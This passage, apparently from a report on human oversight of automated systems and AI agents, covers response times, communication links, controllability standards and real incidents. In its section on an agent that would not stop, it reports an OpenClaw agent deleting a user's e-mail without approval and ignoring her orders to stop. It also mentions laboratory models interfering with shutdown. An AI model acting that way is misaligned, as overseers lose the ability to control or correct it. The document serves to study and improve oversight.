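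A half-minute wait may be acceptable for a cart stopped at a closed door, but not for one rolling towards the stairs. In the earlier example, an overseer who was free had only 9 seconds to spare. With five carts, about a third of requests would wait more than 9 seconds. The hospital could let urgent alerts interrupt routine ones, though this would not help if two carts were in danger at once.

Fan-out also depends on what the hospital counts as interaction time. If it times only the repair, it leaves out the time the overseer needs to remember where the cart was going and what has already happened to it. Adding 30 seconds for this to each one-minute interaction would reduce the fan-out from 10 to 7.

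More fundamentally, the estimate assumes that a robot can be safely neglected. It suits alert-triggered intervention, in which each system runs alone until it sends an alert. It is of little use for live supervision, where the overseer must catch faults that the system does not report, because a person watching ten screens is neglecting nine of them at any moment.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

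The four stages take very different amounts of time in different jobs, which limits the oversight methods available for each job. The timescales below for remote assistance and office work are illustrative.

| Response time | Example | What takes most of the time | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A driver takes over a moving car | Returning to the controls and understanding the road | Live supervision by an attentive person; alerts if the car can stay safe until someone answers |
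| Minutes | A remote assistant helps a vehicle that has stopped | Waiting for a free assistant, who then has to understand the scene | Alert-triggered intervention; approval gates for occasional actions |
| Hours | A manager approves an AI agent's payment | Waiting until the manager opens the request | Approval gates; vetoes with a long deadline; retrospective review if little harm can build up meanwhile |

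Limits set in advance are possible on all three timescales, because nobody has to respond while the system runs.

Remote assistance depends on the vehicle being able to make itself safe before it requests help. A stopped vehicle can wait several minutes for an assistant, provided it is not blocking an ambulance, but an assistant could not respond quickly enough to correct a skid.

In an office, a manager may leave a request unopened for six hours and then approve it in ten seconds, so a long response time does not mean that anyone has thought carefully. The company should record the waiting time and the decision time separately, since more staff would shorten the wait but would not necessarily improve a ten-second decision.

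Some office approvals also take much longer than usual, because managers fall ill and go on holiday. The company can name a deputy, but it also has to decide whether the software should cancel or send a payment if nobody has answered after two days. Sending it would turn the approval gate into a veto, because the payment would go out unless someone stopped it in time.

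## What happens when the communication link is slow or fails?

A remote overseer needs the link to work in both directions, but one direction can fail while the other still works. If the hospital's overseer still receives the cart's camera picture but commands no longer get through, the overseer can see the cart rolling towards the stairs but can't stop it. If the picture freezes while commands still work, the overseer could stop the cart but can't see that it needs stopping.

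### Four measures of a link

Aviation has had to define what a good link is, because the pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft sits on the ground. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes the command and control link (C2 link) as the only connection between that pilot and the aircraft. It reports that ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, is developing requirements for the link's availability, continuity and integrity, and limits on how long it can be interrupted. ICAO's standards for these links are due to apply by November 2026. The table also covers delay and shows how each kind of failure affects an overseer.

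| Measure | What it asks | Effect on the overseer's view | Effect on commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | How long does a message take? | The overseer sees the past | Commands arrive after the situation has changed |
| Availability | Does the link work when someone needs it? | The overseer sees nothing | Nobody can send any |
| Continuity | Does it keep working until an exchange is complete? | The picture breaks off partway through an event | The overseer may not know whether a command arrived |
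| Integrity | Do messages arrive without undetected errors? | The overseer sees a wrong value that looks right | The system may carry out a wrong command |

Poor integrity is the hardest of these problems to notice. A nurse can tell that something is wrong with the link when the screen is blank, but not when it shows a glucose value of 7 and the true value is 4.

An availability percentage also doesn't show whether a link has a few long outages or many short ones. A link with 99.9 per cent availability is down for almost nine hours a year, which could be a single outage or about 86 one-second dropouts a day. A manager who approves payments by e-mail wouldn't notice the one-second gaps, but they could be dangerous for someone steering a vehicle remotely.

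Aviation rules distinguish an interruption from a lost link. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) defines an interruption as a temporary period that has not exceeded the "lost C2 Link decision time" and in which the link is unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or lacking in integrity. National rules on this subject can be almost identical because some authorities copy ICAO's text, as the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji did for *SD-ATELCOM Volume VI* (2025).

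The hospital could use the time margin to set the cart's decision time. In the earlier example, an overseer who was free when the alert arrived stopped the cart with 9 seconds to spare. If the link drops out for longer than that during the emergency, the stop command will arrive too late, so the cart should stop itself after at most 9 seconds without contact. A much shorter decision time would be safer near the stairs, but might stop the cart every time it passed through a lift door.

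How reliable the link must be depends on the job. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, expects the operator of an unmanned aircraft to define the link integrity and availability that each application needs. A company that deploys an AI agent could do the same for the channel that carries its approval requests, which may be just a chat message to an employee's phone.

### How much delay matters

A short delay can make direct remote control of a vehicle unsafe. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies that run self-driving vehicles, cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in that time. A remote driver who brakes for a pedestrian is reacting to a delayed image, and the car moves further while the command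 travels back to it.

The companies told the senator's office that a one-way message takes 100 to 300 milliseconds on average. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to its staff and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility's average was 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

These delays may be less alarming than a comparison with the 300-millisecond finding suggests, because most of the companies' staff do not drive the vehicles. They answer a question or suggest a path, and the vehicle steers and brakes for itself. The senator's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified how much delay makes this kind of assistance dangerous. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, the median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, so an exchange with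 a centre abroad takes about a fifth of a second longer. Waymo also says that advice takes seconds to arrive, so most of that time must come from the person rather than the link.

Delayed advice can be wrong if the road has changed in the meantime. The companies' main defence is that the vehicle checks each suggestion against its own sensors and rejects unsafe ones. The senator's office doubts that this always works, because the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The office suggests that delay may have contributed but offers no evidence that it did, although the case does show that a car can follow bad advice.

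Another defence is to limit what people may do over an imperfect link. Aurora (2026) and other companies explained their arrangements in letters to Senator Markey. Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely only as a last resort, after the car has almost stopped and its software has verified the connection quality. They may drive it at no more than 10 miles per hour, a speed at which the car moves about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

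Delay disrupts live supervision most, because the overseer has to keep up with events. An approval gate still works with a delay of minutes if the action can wait. Limits set in advance need no link while the system runs, though people need one to change them.

### When the emergency also breaks the link

A supplier's availability figure is an average over the year, but an overseer needs the link at particular moments. Suppose an organisation has to intervene in its system 10 times a year over a link with 99.9 per cent availability. If link failures have nothing to do with the events that require intervention, the expected number of times a year that the overseer can't reach the system is

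*10 × 0.001 = 0.01*

or about once in a century. Now suppose that the event which creates the need for intervention also breaks the link in 20 per cent of cases, as a fire might if it burns through a cable. The expected number becomes

*10 × 0.2 = 2*

or about two a year, 200 times as many. Buying a better link hardly helps. An availability of 99.99 per cent would cut the first figure to 0.001 but leave the second at about 2. A second link helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. Two mobile networks may look independent on paper and still lose their masts in the same power cut.

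A link that worked in all ten of last year's interventions may still be unreliable. If its true failure rate were 20 per cent, it would still work ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. The organisation would learn more from listing the events that would require an intervention, and working out what else each one would disable, than from this record.

### The San Francisco power outage

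On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars still sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but many requests came at once, and the backlog delayed the answers.

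Many cars waited where they were, with their hazard lights on. In *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, its account of a city hearing, San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stops, not cars, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) gives a fleet of about 1,000 in the city. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, supports this reading and reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer.

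The SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo, which took almost an hour to respond in one case. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

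The power cut left cars needing help and may have made that help harder to get in two ways. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, which would be the overloaded queue described in the previous section. Axios reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with remote staff. Waymo has not confirmed this. The remedy depends on the cause, since extra staff would shorten a queue but would not help a car without a signal.

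The confirmation check also worked differently in the emergency. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo wrote that a car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a person to answer, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone does. The check is therefore normally closer to optional advice than to required approval. During the outage, some cars did not move on without an answer, so for them approval was in effect required, and there were too few people to give it. When Waymo wrote the letter in February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars.

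Waymo responded mainly by reducing its cars' need to ask for confirmation. It began giving them information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively, and said it was revising confirmation rules it had adopted when its service was much smaller. At the hearing in March 2026, it also described a triage system for urgent problems and more training for its emergency hotline staff. It declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

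Fewer requests should mean a shorter queue in the next outage. But if the cars learn about an outage over the mobile network, the information has to arrive before the network fails. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, has called for a different remedy, federal rules that would require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. On that view, the company should also have a rule for when to withdraw the fleet, so that the decision does not depend on a message from the mayor.

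### Robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

In a later failure, on the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The main suspected cause is the communication link. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that one passenger heard an automated message about a "network issue". It also quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a contributor article on a Chinese technology site, states as fact that the cars stopped where they were because they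 lost contact with the cloud. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, so a lost connection is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

Whatever the cause, the stop put passengers in danger. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man whose car halted in the middle of a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides. He could open the doors but did not dare get out. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

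China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the incident and had restored them by July, according to San Vicente (2026), *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. In August, Baidu's cars began to reappear in Wuhan's outer districts, away from the busiest roads.

### Choosing the lost-link behaviour

People have to decide in advance what a system will do if it loses contact. The main choices are to stop, continue the approved plan, return, or reduce what the system can do.

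| Lost-link behaviour | Example | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The hospital cart halts in a corridor | The system can safely wait where it is | It may block others or halt halfway through a task |
| Continue the approved plan | A survey drone flies the rest of its route | Conditions are predictable and the plan is short | Nobody can cancel a plan that has become harmful |
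| Return | The drone flies back to its launch point | The way back is clear and the battery is sufficient | The way back may have changed |
| Reduce capability | An AI agent may read files but not send messages | Some of the work is harmless | The designers may misjudge which part that is |

Stopping is usually the most cautious choice for the cart, but it can be dangerous for other systems. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and an insulin pump that stops for long enough harms the patient. The pump should instead reduce its capability, for instance by cancelling any unusual dose awaiting approval while continuing a low background rate that the doctor approved earlier. If an AI agent halts halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, both databases may be left incomplete. The agent should finish or undo the step it has begun and then wait.

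Where a vehicle stops matters a lot. Aurora wrote to Senator Markey that a truck whose request for help goes unanswered will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Either would have been better than halting in a traffic lane in Wuhan, but the vehicle has to find a safe place without help. According to the article on the Chinese technology site, a draft Chinese national standard would require a vehicle to rely on its own system to respond reasonably when its communications are unstable or remote help fails.

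A safe stop may also last only a limited time. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that about a dozen Waymo cars sat in gridlock after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 for so long that some ran out of battery. The link had not failed, but a car waiting for a lost link to return could also run out of battery.

Organisations also have to consider what happens when every system makes the same choice at once. A hundred taxis stopping together can close a city's main roads, whereas a single stopped taxi is only a nuisance. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's software and remote assistants treat each car as independent.

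The cart can use these behaviours in sequence. It might slow down as soon as contact becomes unreliable, continue to the next corridor bay if the path is clear, and stop there. When the link returns, the cart should report what it did while disconnected and discard any outdated commands. Otherwise, it could obey a "move forward" command that the overseer sent before someone stepped in front of it. May Mobility already blocks expired commands to its vehicles.

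### Approving a whole plan

Nobody on Earth can supervise a Mars rover in real time, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel one way, depending on where the planets are. Suppose the one-way delay is 20 minutes and a rover moves at 4 centimetres a second. If its camera shows a hazard, a stop command from Earth will arrive 40 minutes after the camera took the picture, by which time the rover could have travelled nearly 100 metres.

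People therefore approve the rover's work in larger units. They study what it has sent back, then agree on and send the rover a plan for the next period of work. The rover carries out the plan within limits they have set, for example by stopping if the ground tilts it too far. People examine the results before they approve the next plan.

Oversight of a Mars rover combines an approval gate for the plan, limits set in advance for its execution and a review afterwards. This works well on Mars because the terrain changes slowly and a rover that stops can usually wait. Those conditions may not hold elsewhere. For example, a plan for buying shares may be out of date within seconds.

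A company could use the same arrangement for an AI agent that works overnight while its overseer sleeps. The approved plan would have to state which files the agent may change, how much it may spend, which events should make it stop, and when the approval ends. If the plan were only "reorganise the customer records", the agent would make nearly all the decisions. The agent's software also has to enforce the limits, because an agent can depart from a plan that looked sensible, as the agent in the simulated company did.

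Approving more work at once lets the agent do more before anyone can correct it. If a mistake in the first hour of an eight-hour plan spoils everything after it, the agent can waste the other seven hours or spread the damage. The company should approve shorter plans when the agent is new or the task is unfamiliar, and require a new approval before any step where a mistake would be unacceptable.

### What silence should mean for a software agent

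An agent that asks for approval and gets no reply cannot tell why. The overseer may have read the request and still be thinking, or may be asleep. The request may have gone to a spam folder, or the approval may have been lost on its way back. The agent's software has to treat all these cases the same way unless its designers provide more information.

If silence counts as consent, an unanswered request goes ahead without anyone's approval, so the approval gate becomes a veto. A veto protects people only if the overseer received the request and had time to refuse. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests they answer. The table shows what share of all harmful requests would go ahead under each rule.

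| Requests that nobody answers in time | Silence means no | Silence means yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 55% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The two rules are equally safe when the reviewer answers every request, so a trial in quiet conditions would not reveal the difference. In a crisis like the one in San Francisco, when requests pile up, the rule that silence means yes removes the protection just when people need it most. A fraudster could also easily exploit this rule by triggering so many requests that the harmful one times out and is approved.

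Treating silence as refusal blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones, and leaving an invoice unpaid or a security update uninstalled can also do damage. People whose work is held up by unanswered requests may also push to remove the approval gate. The company can reduce these problems by passing an unanswered request to a second person, or by letting the agent continue with other work that does not depend on the answer.

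For some actions, a veto may be the better choice. Little can go wrong if an agent proposes to move a meeting by half an hour and goes ahead when nobody objects. The company should describe this arrangement as a veto and check that the overseer receives the notices. An automatic receipt from the overseer's device would show that a notice arrived, though not that anyone read it. The agent should not start counting down to the deadline until it gets that receipt.

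An approval can also arrive too late to be valid. A manager who agrees at 9 a.m. to buy 500 parts at the current price has not agreed to buy them at 5 p.m. at double the price. Each approval should therefore apply only to the exact action in the request and expire after a set time.

A lost reply can make the agent do the same thing twice. Suppose the manager approves a payment to a supplier and the agent makes it, but the bank's confirmation never arrives. The agent assumes the payment failed and asks the manager to approve it again. The manager remembers wanting it paid and approves. If the agent sends both requests to the bank with the same reference number, and the bank accepts each number only once, the supplier receives one payment.

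## Can the system be stopped, corrected or its actions reversed?

A command that reaches the system prevents harm only if the system carries it out in time. The hospital's overseer can't prevent harm by pressing stop if the cart's brakes have failed or the cart has already fallen down the stairs.

### What makes a system controllable

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. It sets two conditions:

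- **Observation:** the system can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- **Command:** the system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A controller is an authorised person or another external agent, so a separate program that halts the cart counts, but an AI system cannot be its own controller. ISO/IEC describes a controllable system as two joined systems, one that does the AI's work and one that makes control possible. It would be sensible to build the control system so that it keeps working when the AI goes wrong.

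The cart meets the observation condition if it reports its speed and position, but not if it reports only "on duty", which could mean that it is waiting at a door or rolling towards the stairs. ISO/IEC recommends that designers define states that are meaningful for the system's work, that qualified people can observe and that last long enough to act on. It also accepts that some states of a deep learning system may never be identified, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance.

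The overseer can also be shown false information. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of control pages exposed to the internet for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and can manage e-mail, files and calendars. O'Reilly said that an intruder could use such a page to filter out messages or alter the agent's replies before the owner saw them. The owner could still send commands, but would be choosing them based on false information.

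Commands enter a system through control points, the parts of its interface where a controller can apply a control. A control point can be a physical switch, a software function or a receiver for signals. An overseer needs one control point to stop the cart, but also needs control of the steering to bring it back to a corridor bay.

A transfer of control happens when one controller releases the control points and another takes them over, for example when a remote overseer hands the cart to a porter standing beside it. The transfer itself does not slow the cart, so the porter still has to brake. It also takes time and energy and affects the surroundings, and ISO/IEC wants designers to keep all three within reasonable limits. In the earlier example, an overseer who was free had 9 seconds to spare. If that overseer had to spend 10 seconds logging in before the stop control appeared, the stop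 would come a second too late.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, studied systems that steer a car to keep it in its lane and listed three other ways a transfer of control can go wrong: the driver gets too little time, the system fails to disengage when the driver asks it to, or the driver is confused about who is responsible for steering. Using one of the study's two methods of analysis, NHTSA also found that there could be times when neither the driver nor the car is steering.

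### Unsafe, out of control and working as specified

TS 8200 classifies any state that is not safe as unsafe, including uncertain states. A hospital that can't tell what its cart is doing should therefore treat the cart as unsafe until someone has checked it.

In the specification, the "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for control instructions or cannot execute feasible ones. Lost-link behaviour addresses only one of the listed causes, lost communication. The other causes are system defects, limited resources and security problems, which need different remedies. For example, if a cart's link works but its computer is too overloaded to process a stop command, the cart needs a brake that doesn't depend on that computer.

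A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Boeing's MCAS software worked as designed when it responded to a false sensor reading. A monitor that only compared the software's behaviour with its specification would have found no fault. An overseer therefore needs to see the system's effects on the world, such as changes in an aircraft's altitude, as well as whether the software is running normally.

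According to ISO/IEC, a system can also fail to operate as specified without being in an unsafe state. Its example is a financial system that blocks a loan because its AI component has wrongly predicted that the applicant might not repay. The applicant might disagree that this state is safe, because a safe state is supposed to have no unwanted consequences and the refusal is unwanted for someone who needed the loan. Before an organisation relies on a safe state, it has to decide which people's unwanted consequences to take into account.

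The subcommittee that wrote TS 8200 also has a draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It was open for public comment until 16 February 2026.

### The car industry's meaning of controllability

Car makers use "controllability" in a different sense. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part of the standard ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault matters, and how controllable it is. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on motors built into a car's wheels, explains that these ratings together determine a safety integrity level from A to D. Level D has the most stringent safety requirements.

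The consultancy Kugler Maag defines controllability in this sense as the extent to which people in danger can still avoid injury by reacting in time. Its four classes range from C0, for malfunctions that people can generally control, to C3, for those that are difficult or impossible to control. The higher the class, the smaller the share of people who could avoid the harm. Almost any driver would stay in the lane if the radio suddenly turned itself up, but few could if the steering failed on a motorway bend. The ratings refer to average drivers, so engineers first have to define what an average driver can do.

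The person who reacts is usually the driver but may be a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. The pedestrian avoids the harm without observing the car's internal state or sending it a command, so this is not control in the sense of TS 8200. Conversely, an AI agent with an excellent stop function could still do its damage before anyone could use it. The agent would be controllable under TS 8200 but would do badly by the criterion that ISO 26262 applies to cars. A buyer whose supplier describes a product as "controllable" should ask which meaning the supplier intends.

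ISO 26262 also excludes a system's nominal performance, or how well it works when nothing has malfunctioned. For this reason, NHTSA's lane-keeping study does not cover failures in which the sensors work but misread the road, for instance in poor light. NHTSA noted that such failures need a separate analysis. A favourable controllability class therefore provides no evidence about an AI system that is unsafe while working as specified.

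The steering wheel illustrates both meanings. NHTSA describes how designers can limit the turning force of a lane-keeping system, for example to 3 newton-metres, so that a driver can overpower it. The limit lets the driver override the system without a button, and should allow more drivers to recover from a steering fault. The drawback is that it may also prevent the system from handling sharper bends.

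### Four ways to intervene

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system. A product may support some of these interventions but not others.

| Intervention | What the manager does | What it requires | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores the agent's advice to use a certain supplier | The output has no effect until someone acts on it | The agent may give the same bad advice tomorrow |
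| Override | Changes an order from 500 parts to 50 before it goes out | Access to the order before it takes effect | The next order may contain the same error |
| Reverse | Cancels an order that the agent has already placed | A record of the order and a supplier who agrees | The agent may order the parts again |
| Halt | Suspends the agent | A stop control that works | Earlier orders still stand |

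Disregarding an output is the only one of these interventions that needs no command, but it is useless once the agent can place orders by itself. The manager will often need several interventions in the right sequence. If the agent has placed ten wrong orders, the manager should halt it before cancelling them. Otherwise, the agent might detect that the parts are missing and buy them again.

A halt can also interrupt the agent between two steps that belong together, such as paying for an order and recording the payment. Designers can prevent this by combining the steps into what TS 8200 calls an atomic operation, which is guaranteed to be performed either completely or not at all. The halt then takes effect only before or after the operation.

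An attempt to halt the system may also fail. TS 8200 suggests that a system which can't reach its intended state can return to its original state, then try again or stay there. This is harmless if a parked cart fails to start. But if a moving cart fails to stop, returning to its original state means it keeps driving, so the designers need a second way to stop it.

### When an action cannot be undone

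A stop command can prevent only harm that has not happened yet. Suppose an AI agent starts deleting an inbox of 3,000 messages at five a second. If its owner stops it after 2 minutes, 600 messages are gone and 2,400 are safe. Now suppose the agent sends one payment to a fraudster. A stop command that arrives a second later saves none of the money, however well the stop button works, because the payment has gone out.

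ISO/IEC warns that a change of state in an AI system can have side effects on its environment or the objects it handles, and that people cannot always restore these to their original condition. It asks for particular care in material processing and manufacturing, where a robot cannot reverse a cut in a sheet of metal. Software actions can also be irreversible even when files are backed up, for example when a confidential e-mail has been sent and read.

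People often call an action reversible when they can only compensate for its effects. A doctor cannot remove a dose of insulin from a patient but can give sugar to counteract it, and the patient is in danger until the sugar works. A company that recovers a mistaken payment after three months has still gone without the money for that time.

An action can often be reversed only for a limited time. If an e-mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, a reviewer who checks weekly can restore a wrongly deleted message, but one who checks quarterly will usually be too late. The reviewer also needs a record of what the agent changed. Without one, the company might have to restore a complete backup from the day before, which would also erase everything that people and the agent had done correctly since then.

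Designers can make more actions reversible. They can let an agent archive messages but not delete them, save a new version of a file next to the old one, or leave e-mails as drafts. Keeping everything uses storage, and some information has to be deleted eventually, for example when a customer asks for its deletion. To prevent bad actions that can't be reversed, someone has to review each irreversible action before approving it, or forbid the agent to take such actions.

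### The agent that did not stop

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the e-mail of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, who wrote that she could not stop it from her phone (Fortune, 2026). She had asked the agent, which ran on a Mac mini computer, to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to Tom's Hardware, she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, before she ran to the computer and ended its processes there.

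The accounts differ on the damage. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete e-mails. All the accounts depend on Yue's own posts, which include screenshots of her orders to stop. The posts are good evidence that a stop instruction can fail in ordinary use, but they don't show how often this happens.

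The approval gate had failed before the stop command did. Goldman writes that Yue's arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent lost her original instruction. According to the AI Incident Database, Yue said this happened during context compaction, in which software condenses the record of a long session to fit what the model can process at once. Her gate was only a sentence in that record, and once it was lost, nothing else prevented the agent from acting without her approval. If the e-mail account's permissions had blocked the agent from deleting messages, that block would have remained in place. A small test inbox may also never fill the record enough to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful trials might not have revealed the problem.

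It is less clear why the orders to stop had no effect, but OpenClaw's documentation suggests how such a failure can arise. *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases, such as "stop", "please stop" and "do not do that", that abort a task if the user sends nothing else in the message. By default, OpenClaw passes other messages to the agent as guidance at its next step. "Stop deleting my e-mails!" is not on the list, so the agent would have to interpret it like any other request. Programs that the agent has left running in the background need a separate command, which the instructions tell the user to ask the agent to run, so a user who no longer trusts the agent would still depend on it to stop those programs.

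The developers added many of these phrases in version 2026.2.24, whose number is the date of the day after Goldman's article. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) do not mention Yue, so the timing may be a coincidence. A longer list makes a frightened user more likely to find a phrase that works, but with a button the user would not have to guess.

Yue finally stopped the agent through the computer's operating system, which worked without the agent having to understand anything. This was an ordinary function that people can use as a control, which TS 8200 recognises alongside controls designed for the purpose. She had to be near the machine to use it. A company whose agent runs in a distant data centre needs an equivalent that the overseer can use from anywhere, such as a way to suspend the agent's accounts. Suspending them may still not recall work that the agent has already passed to other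 services.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was trying to avoid being stopped. In some laboratory experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Critics object that the scenarios were artificial and the instructions conflicted, so the models may only have been trying to finish their task.

### Which methods fail when something is missing

The oversight methods differ in how much they depend on observing the system, commanding it and reversing its actions. Where the table shows no command, nobody can instruct the system while it is running.

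| Method | No observation | No command | No reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The approver can only guess | Works if the system cannot act without approval | Works if the approver catches the error |
| Live supervision | Fails | Fails | Works only if the overseer acts before the harm |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Fails, because nothing triggers the alert | Fails, because nobody can act on the alert | Works only if the alert comes early enough |
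| Retrospective review | Fails | Works if people can change the system afterwards | Prevents repetition but does not repair the harm |
| Limits set in advance | Existing limits may hold, but nobody learns whether they suit | Works if the limits enforce themselves | Works if the limits exclude the harmful action |

Live supervision and alert-triggered intervention are the most fragile oversight methods because staff must be able to observe the system and command it at the same moment. If either ability is missing, more attentive staff can't make up for it.

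An approval gate needs less, because someone who can't see enough to judge a request can still refuse it, and refusing is safe if the delay does no harm. But the gate has to be part of something the agent cannot change or lose, such as its permissions. Limits set in advance, such as a spending cap, also need to be enforced outside the agent, for example by the bank, because a cap that exists only in the agent's instructions can be lost, as Yue's instruction was.

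Retrospective review requires reliable records, even though it doesn't require live commands. If an agent keeps no log or can edit its own, the reviewer may be judging a false account. When harm is irreversible, review alone is enough only if the organisation can accept the harm happening once. It may accept a clumsy e-mail to a customer, but not an e-mail that tells one patient another's diagnosis.

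An agent that writes to patients may meet both conditions of TS 8200 by logging every message and having a stop button that works immediately, but it still can't take back a message it has sent. Stopping it after the first wrong e-mail protects only the patients it has not yet written to, so the hospital has to approve messages beforehand or deny the agent access to diagnoses.

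## How should the factors be combined into a choice?

Suppose a company is deciding how to oversee an AI agent that pays suppliers by instant bank transfer. The company scores two methods out of ten on each factor and adds up the scores.

| Factor | Live supervision | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 8 |
| Understanding | 9 | 6 |
| Link | 10 | 6 |
| Controllability | 9 | 7 |
| **Total** | **28** | **27** |

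Live supervision scores highest by one point, although the transfer takes effect as soon as the agent sends it. Even an attentive employee with a perfect link and a good stop button could not stop it.

An intervention works only if every step works, so it makes more sense to multiply the factors than to add them. If time, understanding, the communication link and the controls were each adequate in 90 per cent of emergencies, and they failed independently, the intervention would succeed in 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of emergencies. If any one factor were never adequate, the intervention would always fail.

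An organisation should therefore choose in two stages. For each kind of action, it first rules out every method that fails on a factor the method depends on:

- **Time:** Is the time margin still positive if the overseer responds slowly?
- **Understanding:** Can the overseer tell a harmful action from a harmless one with the information they will have? For limits set in advance, can the people who set them foresee the conditions?
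- **Link:** Does the method still prevent harm when nobody can reach the overseer?
- **Controllability:** Can the overseer block, stop or undo the action?

It then compares the remaining methods by cost and how much harm they prevent. The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 also puts reaction time before the selection of measures.

### Problems with ruling methods out

The factors can affect each other. Extra time can make up for poor understanding, because an employee who has an hour to check a payment can ring the supplier, but it can't make up for a broken stop control. The company can therefore hold payments for an hour and put the new arrangement through the first stage. It shouldn't let a high score for time automatically offset a low one for understanding, because the employee may have nobody to ring.

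A pass or fail test also hides differences of degree. An intervention that works 66 per cent of the time would be good enough for an agent that books meeting rooms, but not for an insulin pump. The pass mark depends on how severe the harm could be, so the two stages are not completely separate. It still helps to set the pass mark before anyone works out the costs, because otherwise managers will be tempted to lower it until the cheapest method passes.

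A method that fails the first stage may be worth keeping as an extra safeguard. An employee who watches the payments can't stop the first fraudulent one but might notice a pattern by the third. But the company can't rely on that employee to prevent the loss.

If no method passes, the company has to slow the agent down, restrict what it can do or not use it. Adding up scores would never lead to this conclusion, because one of the methods always has the highest total.

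### What an approval gate is worth

In the second stage, an approval gate pays for itself if

*p × d × L > c*

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay.

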